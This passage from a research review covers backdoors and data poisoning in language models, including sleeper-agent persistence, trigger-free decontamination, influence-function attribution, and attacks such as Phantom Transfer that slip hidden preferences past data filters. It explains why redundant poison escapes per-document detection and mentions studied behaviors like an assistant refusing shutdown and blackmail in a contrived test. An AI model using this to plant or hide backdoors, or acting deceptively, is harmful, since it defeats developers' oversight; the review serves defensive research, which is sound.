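A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away, hoping this also removes the original. Huang, Puri and colleagues tried this in 115 experiments with agents based on Qwen3-8B (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). Their triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style.

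Planting the second backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's behavior. When both triggers were the same kind, such as two languages, the original backdoor never survived intact.

Training away the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original. The original's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model to continue the user's task as if the known trigger weren't there, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to point out the known trigger and decline the harmful action.

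Attackers can make this defense harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased each original only about 36% of the time. Training away the new backdoor still brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These are promising results for a method that doesn't require the trigger. But showing that the second backdoor caused them requires a comparison with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning also removed most of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents. Huang and colleagues also found that one model answered normally after the procedure, but its internal state still contained traces of the original trigger. The backdoor may therefore have been partly suppressed, as in the pirate experiments.

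### From sleeper agents to poisoned data

Using *Sleeper Agents* to argue that safety training would fail against real poisoning assumes that the paper's result holds beyond one way of building the model. The replication only partly supports that assumption. Backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning in four of its own five models, but not in the three models from other researchers, and a change of speaking style stopped most of the backdoors that survived. Backdoors can clearly persist, but nobody yet knows how commonly they do.

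The argument also holds only if a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents resembles one installed by heavy training. The replication used 50,000 to 235,000 triggered examples, which is 200 to 940 times the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment. The triggered examples made up half of the installation data, while the 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training tokens. Heavy installation can also damage a model enough that a developer would notice. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterward. Poisoning at realistic doses leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged.

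The order of training also differs. A sleeper agent learns its backdoor just before researchers try to remove it, whereas poison in pretraining data is mixed with clean text from the start, and all of post-training comes afterward. This gives later training more chances to weaken the backdoor, but it could also tie the behavior more closely to the model's general knowledge. The sleeper-agent experiments described here can't show which effect is larger, because in all of them researchers installed the backdoor by fine-tuning.

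Most of the evidence suggests that a small dose produces a less durable backdoor than a large one. The replication team saved copies of the 70-billion-parameter models at different stages of installing the backdoor, then tried to remove it from each. It was generally harder to remove from copies with more installation training. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong backdoors is consistent with this. A dose near the threshold should therefore tend to produce a fragile backdoor, even if it works well when first tested.

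But backdoors don't become steadily more persistent with more poisoning. The most resistant model in the replication was trained on the fewest triggered examples, and in the tests on fifteen other backdoors, longer installation stopped increasing persistence beyond a certain point. The Llama backdoor of Souly and colleagues faded regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

It may not be possible to rank backdoors by persistence. Souly and colleagues spread poison through training in two different ways and compared the resulting backdoors. One weakened faster at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps of clean training, so their ranking depends on when the developer stops training.

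*Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that developers can't assume safety training will remove a backdoor, especially one planted by a supplier who controlled all of a model's training. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can only place a few hundred documents on the web. Experiments that poison pretraining data and then apply post-training are more relevant to that attacker. In those experiments, some poisoned behaviors survived post-training, but not at the smallest doses.

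### Sleeper agents as tests of defenses

Researchers call models like these "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. Their main advantage is that researchers know the trigger and the behavior, so they can measure how much of the backdoor a defense removes. If a developer searches a model that might have been poisoned and finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed. Hubinger's team discovered the weakness of adversarial training only because they could test the model with the real trigger.

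A failed defense is usually more informative than a successful one. If a method can't remove a backdoor that researchers planted themselves, developers shouldn't rely on it against an unknown one. A success may only mean the backdoor was fragile. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that when auditors fine-tune a model to make it reveal deceptive behavior, the fine-tuning may erase the behavior and create an illusion of success. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing model organisms behave unnaturally in other ways, and that researchers need more natural ones.

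How researchers train a model organism also affects how easily others can find its hidden behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each family of models, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. One inspection method still identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. The ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. A defense that works on one model organism might therefore fail on another with the same outward behavior.

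Hubinger has a similar reservation about inspecting the internals of the original sleeper agents. He thinks they may have learned something like a standing instruction to be deceptive, and that a model that developed deceptive behavior on its own could represent it differently. This is less of a problem for tests that measure only behavior.

Model organisms are still worth using despite these problems, but they require more care. Before testing a new defense, researchers should check that the backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning, and after the test they should train the model further to see whether the backdoor returns. They should also vary how they install the backdoor. Tests of defenses against data poisoning should include models that learned their backdoors from small doses during pretraining, since a defense that works on a backdoor installed with half of the training data may miss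 the weaker traces left by a few hundred documents.

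## What it means for influence to be sparse or diffuse

A developer who discovers a backdoor can use training data attribution methods to look for the training documents that caused it. Influence is sparse when a small fraction of examples accounts for most of a behavior, and diffuse when the behavior comes from small contributions by very many examples. The search is easier when influence is sparse. But a group of documents can cause a backdoor even when no single document in it makes any difference, so the answer to which documents caused the backdoor depends on whether one considers them individually or as a group.

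### Training again without an example

The influence of an example is the difference it makes to train the model again without it. Let f be a number that measures the behavior, such as the attack success rate or the log-probability of a certain answer. For any group S of examples in a dataset D,

influence of S = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without S)

A positive value means that the examples promote the behavior. When S contains a single example, researchers call this the leave-one-out effect.

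Measuring influence directly takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a faster attribution method, checked its scores against real retraining for only 50 examples on a small model, GPT-2. This took 2,550 training runs because, for each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example.

The repeated seeds are necessary because two runs on identical data produce different models, and the effect of one example can be smaller than that difference. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes an example's average effect across training runs from its effect on one particular model when the starting weights and data order are held fixed. The two can differ a lot near a backdoor's threshold, where Pallakonda and colleagues found that the random seed alone can determine whether the attack works. A single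 retraining could therefore make a harmless document look decisive.

### The influence-function estimate

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from one trained model. For an example z and trained weights θ, the formula is

influence of z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

This is the rate at which f changes as z gets more weight in training. One copy among N examples has a weight of 1/N, so dividing the rate by N gives the effect of adding or removing a single copy.

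The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the model's error on the example, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.

The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, H, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. One example moves the weights much further in flat directions than in steep ones, because the rest of the data constrains them less there. In the two-weight regression used earlier to explain dilution, the trigger is rare, so almost no clean data constrains its weight. With a million clean examples, one more poisoned example moves the trigger weight about 20,000 times as far as the task weight.

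The first factor, ∇f(θ), is the gradient of the behavior, which converts a shift in the weights into a change in what the model does. An example can therefore move the weights a lot and still have no influence on a behavior that doesn't depend on those weights.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, that there is only one minimum, and that the change in the data is small enough for a straight line to describe its effect. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since a model with 52 billion weights would have a Hessian with more than 10²¹ entries. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones.

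*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence-function estimates with leave-one-out retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap arose because retraining starts from fresh weights while the formula starts from the trained ones, because a stabilizing term keeps the estimate close to the trained weights, and because developers stop training before it has fully converged. Calculation errors accounted for less of it.

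In neural networks, the estimates come much closer to the answer to a different question, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It asks which weights minimize

D(θ, θₛ) + ε·L(z, θ) + (d/2)·‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ are the trained weights, D measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved, ε is the extra weight on the example, and d sets the penalty for moving the weights. In other words, it nudges a finished model toward or away from one example while holding everything else as still as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

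Testing small changes around a finished model's weights can reveal which data the model is sensitive to, but may not reliably show whether a backdoor would have formed in the first place. If the model has fully learned a backdoor, the backdoor may still work after any of these changes.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to four pretrained language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had stopped at 300 million. They chose answers ranging from the name of the first US president to an assistant's refusal to be shut down. For each answer, they scored how much millions of 512-token training sequences influenced it.

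They measured influence in nats, the natural unit of log-probability. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7.

In the 52-billion-parameter model, the 500 highest influence scores from a scan of more than 5 million sequences followed a power law for most answers. In a power law, very high scores are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer.

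No small set of training sequences explained an answer. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues plotted the score distributions for eight answers, and no score exceeded 1, although the answers contained far more than 1 nat of information. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which summarizes the work, places the model's behavior between copying a few examples and drawing evenly on millions.

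Smaller models can depend more heavily on single passages. One of the chosen answers was a joke about Canadian politics that mentioned the band Nickelback. In the 810-million-parameter model, a passage about the band had an influence of 2.57, enough to multiply the answer's probability by 13. For the largest model, the passage that Grosse and colleagues show is a satire about local politics, with an influence of 0.096.

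The percentages are rough. They count only positive influence, which exaggerates the role of weak examples if many small positive and negative effects cancel. The scan also covered only part of the training data and only some of each model's weights. More importantly for poisoning, the behaviors studied were ordinary ones that many parts of the corpus could support. A backdoor with an invented trigger has no such support, so the result doesn't imply that backdoors are diffuse too.

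### A power law in numbers

Influence can be concentrated and diffuse at once. Suppose the example ranked k-th has an influence proportional to 1/k^0.8. The second-ranked example then has 57% of the influence of the first, and the thousandth has 0.4%. The table gives the strongest examples' share of the total influence in a small and a large corpus.

| Strongest examples | Corpus of 1 million | Corpus of 1 billion |
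|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 250 | 14% | 3.4% |
| Top 1% | 36% | 39% |
| Top 10% | 61% | 63% |

Influence is concentrated in both corpora in the sense that a tenth of the examples accounts for most of it. But the number of influential examples is still large, so influence is also diffuse. In the smaller corpus, half of the total influence comes from about 41,000 examples, and the strongest single example contributes almost nothing.

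Suppose the influences were additive and totaled 10 nats. Removing the strongest example would lower the answer's log-probability by 0.13 nats, which few users would notice. Removing the top 1% would lower it by 3.6 nats and cut the probability to less than 3% of its original value, but that would require finding 10,000 documents in the small corpus or 10 million in the large one.

As with doses of poison, a fixed percentage of examples and a fixed number of examples give different results as the corpus grows. In this example, making the corpus a thousand times larger hardly changes the top 1%'s share of the influence, but it cuts the strongest example's share to about a quarter of what it was. The exponent of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the calculation applies the power law to every example, whereas Grosse and colleagues fitted theirs only to the extreme tail.

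### Why redundant poison can look harmless

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and that the corpus contains 500. If a developer deletes any one of them and retrains the model, the backdoor still works. Deleting 250 at random would also leave enough. The backdoor fails only when few remain, and it never forms if all 500 are deleted. Each document has close to zero influence on its own, even though the group is responsible for the entire backdoor, so an auditor who tested the documents one at a time would clear all of them.

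If there were instead exactly 250 documents and a perfectly sharp threshold, deleting any one would destroy the backdoor. Each document's individual influence would then equal the whole effect, and the 250 influences would add up to 250 times the actual effect. Adding up individual influences can therefore miss almost all of the group's effect or greatly overstate it.

Real thresholds are more gradual. In the two-weight regression, with plenty of clean data, P poisoned examples give the trigger a weight of P/(P + 50). The table compares deleting each example on its own with deleting all of them together.

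| Poisoned examples | Trigger weight | Lost by deleting one | Sum of the individual losses | Lost by deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The individual influences of 10 poisoned examples add up to most of the group's effect, but those of 500 add up to only 9% of it. Beyond about 50 examples, adding more makes the backdoor stronger but the sum of individual influences smaller. An attacker who plants more than the minimum number of poisoned documents therefore also makes each one harder to identify by its own effect.

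The effect of one poisoned example can also depend on the others. The success rate of the four examples that Muhamed and colleagues chose would fall by 43 percentage points without the last one. A single example has a large influence here because the attack uses close to the minimum number it needs.

The usual estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples, which is positive when both shift the model in ways that change the behavior similarly. In six tests with simple classifiers and small image networks, the corrected score tracked the effects of actually removing groups better than the sum did.

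Such corrections still extrapolate from the trained model, so they are unreliable for predicting the effect of removing all of an attack's examples. In the regression with 500 poisoned examples, the straight-line estimate of the loss from deleting all of them is 0.08, and extending it to second order raises it to 0.16. The actual loss is 0.91.

The standard score has another weakness with repeated content. A language model's error on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token. Compare this with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients are related by

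gradient of the error = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the first gradient is a hundredth of the second. Learning an example thoroughly therefore lowers its score. This should affect poison with a predictable response, such as a fixed command, more than poison that ends in random characters, which no model can predict confidently.

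Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. They ranked all the documents by estimated influence and counted how many of the true sources ranked at the top. In one task, when the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of true sources recovered fell from 70% to 45% with EK-FAC and from about 90% to below 10% with TRAK, two widely used methods for estimating influence.

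Three methods, including EK-FAC, again gave nearly perfect results in this task when they used the log-odds gradient and scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. The documents had evidently left traces in the model, and averaging over every token had hidden them. But this test measures only whether a method can recognize the documents that taught a fact, not how much deleting one of them would change the model.

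### Tests against real changes to the data

Researchers doubted group estimates before anyone applied them to large language models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that predicted group effects correlated with the actual effects across many real datasets, but that the predictions could be far off in size. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general.

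Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a case close to the thought experiment in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2, an assistant with 7 billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 harmless ones. The model then complied with 90% of harmful test requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone. The 20 examples were decisive as a group, but when Li and colleagues used three influence methods to find the training example that had most influenced a harmful answer, each method picked one of the 20 at most 7% of the time, compared with the 8% expected by chance.

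A much simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce a similar internal state in the model, succeeded 98% of the time, so the harmful examples were not intrinsically hard to find. Li and colleagues blame incomplete training and errors in approximating the Hessian. They also note that a change in the weights does not always produce a matching change in behavior.

Calculating influence more exactly can remove much of the error for small changes to the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided the usual approximations by tracing the effect of each example's weight back through every step of training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on data with random 1% subsets missing and compared the resulting losses on test questions with their predictions. The correlation was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

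Each test question takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The estimates also became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because they are still linear. Success with removing a random 1% of the data doesn't extend to removing a complete set of redundant poison, even though such a set may be far less than 1% of the data, because a random 1% contains few members of any particular group.

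Estimates also predict the effects of small additions reasonably well. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a method called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and its full corpus of 160 billion tokens. They took a highly ranked passage, trained the finished model on it for a single step, and measured how much the probability of a given fact rose. Passages found by TrackStar raised it more than those found by keyword search, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only reinforced common names or the kind of answer to expect. A human investigator would therefore not always pick out the documents that affect an answer most.

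Two studies from late 2026 tested influence scores by retraining models on altered data. In September, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) studied whether four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most encourage or discourage this, then deleted those examples or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted.

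Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behavior strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on a safety benchmark, where higher is safer, from a follow-up test on refusing harmful requests. The selected examples are those that should most encourage refusal, so deleting them should lower the score.

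| Change to the fine-tuning data | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete the examples | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the 2.5% of examples scored as important did slightly less damage than deleting random ones. The scores were still somewhat useful, because rewriting worked better on the examples they selected. The data may be redundant, with the remaining 97.5% teaching the same behavior well enough. Inaccurate scores could also explain the deletion result, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

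Poisoning experiments show that a small set of examples can change a behavior that those examples weren't responsible for. They don't show that the model's ordinary behaviors depend on a few examples, or that deleting a few could remove those behaviors.

In November, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores for pretraining data in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and matching models without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They considered only test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences must have mattered in those cases. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

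On average, the right sentences scored higher, but the success rate varied widely. With the best methods, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", compared with 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected.

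A sentence outside the removed group may still influence a model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help it learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain a model without these indirect examples, so the examples' actual influence is unknown.

These tests support using influence scores as clues to relevant data, and the best methods can predict the effect of small changes to the training data. But the tests give little reason to treat a low score as proof that a document is harmless, or to expect that deleting the highest-scoring documents will remove a behavior.

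### Three senses of concentration

Calling a backdoor "concentrated" can mean that it took few poisoned examples to create, that a few examples account for most of the influence on it, or that the behavior is located in a small part of the model. None of these properties guarantees another. The poisoning experiments described earlier mostly measure how many poisoned examples a backdoor takes, attribution studies measure the influence of examples, and researchers who inspect a model's internals look for where the behavior is located.

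A backdoor can need few poisoned examples and still depend on a lot of other data. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor formed only when many clean number lists accompanied the poisoned ones, so deleting either group would prevent it. Both groups are decisive by the counterfactual definition, but an investigator looking for malicious data would want to find only the poisoned lists.

Influence can also rest on a tiny share of the data that still contains many poisoned examples. The poisoned documents behind Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor were decisive as a group and made up only 0.1% of the corpus, but there were about half a million of them, which is a lot for an attacker who must plant each one.

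A backdoor that takes few poisoned examples to plant can still be spread across many weights. A single poisoned example can backdoor Peinemann and colleagues' linear models. That example points in a random direction, so it changes almost every weight a little. Someone looking for a few altered weights would find nothing unusual, although all the changes lie along a single direction. Whether this backdoor counts as localized therefore depends on looking at individual weights or at combinations of them.

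The two-weight regression shows that we can't infer the number of poisoned examples from how localized a backdoor is. The trigger weight alone makes the backdoor work on inputs outside the poisoned task, whether 10 or 500 poisoned examples set that weight. With 500, the backdoor is as localized as it could be, but no single example has noticeable influence.

Luo and colleagues' work suggests that the same can happen in real models. They used a single direction in a model's internal state that tracks whether a question is unanswerable, even though deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples did not reliably change whether the models declined such questions. The examples furthest along this direction were also not the best ones to rewrite to make a model decline more often, probably because many of them already taught it to decline. This is weaker evidence of location than the regression provides,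 because a direction that tracks a behavior doesn't have to be its only cause.

Grosse and colleagues found similar variation in where influence is located within a model. Averaged over many answers, it was spread about evenly across the layers, but for particular answers it was often concentrated in some of them. The lowest and highest layers mattered more for exact wording and the middle ones for abstract themes. A backdoor tied to an exact string might therefore be in different layers from one tied to a general circumstance, even if both took the same number of poisoned documents to plant.

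## Behaviors spread over many examples

In most backdoor experiments, anyone who knows the attack can recognize the poisoned documents, because each one contains the trigger or shows the behavior. But models have also learned preferences, habits and harmful tendencies from thousands of ordinary-looking examples. In several of these cases, deleting the most suspicious examples made little difference.

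### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output that never mentions it. In their best-known example, a teacher model that favors owls generates lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists begins to favor them too. Nature published the work in April 2026. The finding matters for distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026).

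According to Anthropic's summary, language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the trait, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many examples. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that some references related to the trait might have slipped through the filters. Cloud answers that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. The trait also fails to transfer when the student and teacher come from different base models, which is hard to explain if the lists contain clues that any model could use.

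A leading explanation involves steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that shift its behavior toward a trait. A teacher model that likes owls is shifted in one such direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can fit all the teacher's number lists a little better by shifting the same way. According to *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, many small biases across the dataset add up to the trait, though no single list expresses it.

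Schrodi and colleagues later traced the signal to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen different ones. Influence can therefore be sparse among tokens and still diffuse among documents, if most documents contain a few of these tokens.

### A preference that crosses model families

Subliminal learning is of little use to an outside attacker who lacks access to the target's base model. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) doesn't require that access. A teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote brief answers to ordinary instructions, and filters removed references to the favored subject.

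Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on these answers, then asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favorite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target, while models trained on poisoned answers often did, in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. In a later test on three more models, the rate of naming the target ranged from 6% to 96%.

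The preference passed between models from different companies, so it can't depend on a shared starting point. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so they all link certain wording with a liking for a particular country or leader. This would fit their finding that answers to open-ended prompts, which leave more room for choices of wording, had a stronger effect than answers to factual questions.

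They tested 11 defenses that clean the data before training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after four treatments, the first of which is a baseline.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Filtered by a judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Filtered by a classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
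| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

No defense stopped the attack for all four targets, even though the judge was told the target and the method, and the classifier was trained on real samples of the poison. But some defenses weakened the attack considerably. Paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets in this model, a bigger effect than the "marginal reductions" Draganov and colleagues describe. It did less in GPT-4.1, where the rate for Reagan fell from 80% to 60%. With 50 questions per model, differences of a few points mean little.

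The word-frequency and judge filters failed because none of them flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers. The simpler versions of both flagged a similar or larger share of a clean dataset. The judge's failure is less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model, with a description of the attack, to remove suspicious answers before applying the defenses.

The poisoned datasets in these tests also contained no clean examples. If a filter deletes 5% of such a dataset, every remaining example is still poisoned, so the filter can only help if the deleted examples have more influence than the rest. The tests therefore show that the effect didn't come from a few conspicuous answers, but they didn't measure how well the same filters would protect a mostly clean dataset.

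After an earlier post about the attack, readers suspected that it worked through conspicuous answers, because some of the pro-Stalin data had a recognizable tone. A follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), argues against this, and the team admits that it can't point to the poison even when it knows the target. The team also used steering vectors to produce answers that openly praised the target, then trained models on them without any filtering. Those models named the target or something similar at most 26% of the time, which also suggests that visible content isn't enough.

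### Whether the dose is a share or a count

Phantom Transfer's strength seemed to depend on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. The preference has no trigger, so the clean examples can directly counteract it, as the two-weight regression predicts for triggerless poison.

The test covered only one target (Catholicism), one student model (Gemma 3) and datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, so the poison count at a 40% share varied only by a factor of two. The team also writes in its follow-up that mixing open-ended poisoned examples with an equal amount of clean data had no effect. If a 50% share did nothing, the two datasets with a 40% share may have matched because the poison had little effect in either. A better test would keep the share high enough to have an effect and vary the dataset size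 at least tenfold.

One reader of the follow-up also questioned whether the answers to factual questions contained any poison. Replacing clean examples with these answers made the attack stronger, but this could be only because the clean examples had been counteracting the preference.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which the model favors Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentions a certain politician. It worked in all four models and still worked despite the judge and paraphrasing, although the reverse pairing of trigger and preference worked much worse. Other words related to the politician's country also triggered the preference, but more weakly, so the model had learned a loose theme. The trigger also made the preference harder to detect. When the researchers questioned models directly, a judge found something odd in every evaluation of the version without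 a trigger, but in far fewer evaluations of the triggered version. It also found something odd in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model.

The triggered version was trained on only one mixture, 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so it is unknown whether its effect depends on the proportion of poisoned examples or their number. The regression predicts that the number matters for poison with a trigger. The closest evidence is the German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues, which also relies on a hidden signal in a teacher model's output. Its results don't fit a dependence on either proportion or number.

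| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Poison share | German answers when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The second dataset has more poison than the first by both measures, but its backdoor is weaker, presumably because the dataset has fewer clean lists for contrast. An exact name triggers this backdoor, and the student and teacher are copies of the same model, so Phantom Transfer's looser trigger might behave differently.

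### Removing the data behind ordinary habits

In a 2026 paper, J Rosser, Dohun Lee, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied whether a developer could remove an unwanted habit from an assistant by finding and deleting the fine-tuning examples that caused it. They chose habits that nobody had planted but that appeared after fine-tuning in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. These included putting text in bold, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, and refusing requests.

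To make repeated retraining practical, the team trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's real fine-tuning data. They scored each example's likely contribution to each habit in four ways: EK-FAC influence estimates, two methods based on the model's internal state, and a language model that read the examples. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained, and tested the new model on 100 questions per habit.

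For almost every habit, deleting the highest-scoring examples worked no better than deleting the same number at random. Continuing to delete examples chosen by the language-model judge reduced the both-sides habit, but random deletion reduced it just as fast.

Refusal was the exception, because deleting the examples that scored highest for it reduced refusal more than random deletion did. Adding the highest-scoring quarter of the data to a model trained only on coding examples restored refusal to a higher level than in the model trained without the top-scoring 10%.

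The scoring methods did work on a simpler control problem. The team mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misaligned in general. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How the deleted half was chosen | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
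| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal state | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on the internal state | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad data and removed the misalignment completely, so an inability to read training data doesn't explain the failures on ordinary habits. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the method based on changes in internal state, but left twice as much misalignment. How strongly each remaining bad example affects the model may therefore matter as well as how many remain, although this is one comparison and the difference could be chance.

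The control was much easier than the main task because half of its data came from a single bad source on a recognizable subject, and the team deleted exactly as many examples as that source contained. A method that can separate financial advice from general chat may still fail to find the examples that encourage a model to present both sides. The control therefore can't show whether the ordinary habits come from many examples or from a small set that the methods missed.

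Two other experiments make it less likely that a small set of examples is responsible for the habits. Training only on coding examples, or only on reasoning and science, still produced most of them, although neither subject has much to do with comforting a user. When the team removed all bold formatting from the training examples, the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

### Taught by every example or already present

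These results have two possible explanations. Every example might teach the habit slightly, so that removing it would require deleting most of the dataset. Or the model might already have the habit as part of an assistant character it learned earlier, and almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers might bring that character out. Under both explanations, targeted deletion would fail and coding examples alone would be enough to produce the habit, so the deletion experiments can't distinguish between them.

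The team leans toward the second reading. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had already gone through mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens that included many instructions and worked answers. To check whether the habits already existed at that point, the researchers cut off the fully fine-tuned model's answers just before a habit appeared and let the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits too, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly made the model act consistently as an assistant.

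They also started from a version without mid-training, which hardly ever behaved like an assistant. After four times as much training, this version showed mostly the same habits, but the difference between training on a narrow subject and training on the full mixture was bigger. This would be expected if narrow data brings out a character the model already has but is less able to create one.

The habit of validating feelings doesn't fit this reading well. The continuation test indicated that fine-tuning had taught both this habit and refusal, but targeted deletion affected only refusal. What taught the model to validate feelings may be spread across many examples, or the scoring methods may have missed the examples that matter. One explanation probably doesn't cover all the habits.

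Work at Google DeepMind gives more support to the first reading. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Engels and Nanda studied three traits in a version of Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with those of a different teacher model removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. These two traits therefore came largely from the teacher that wrote the original answers.

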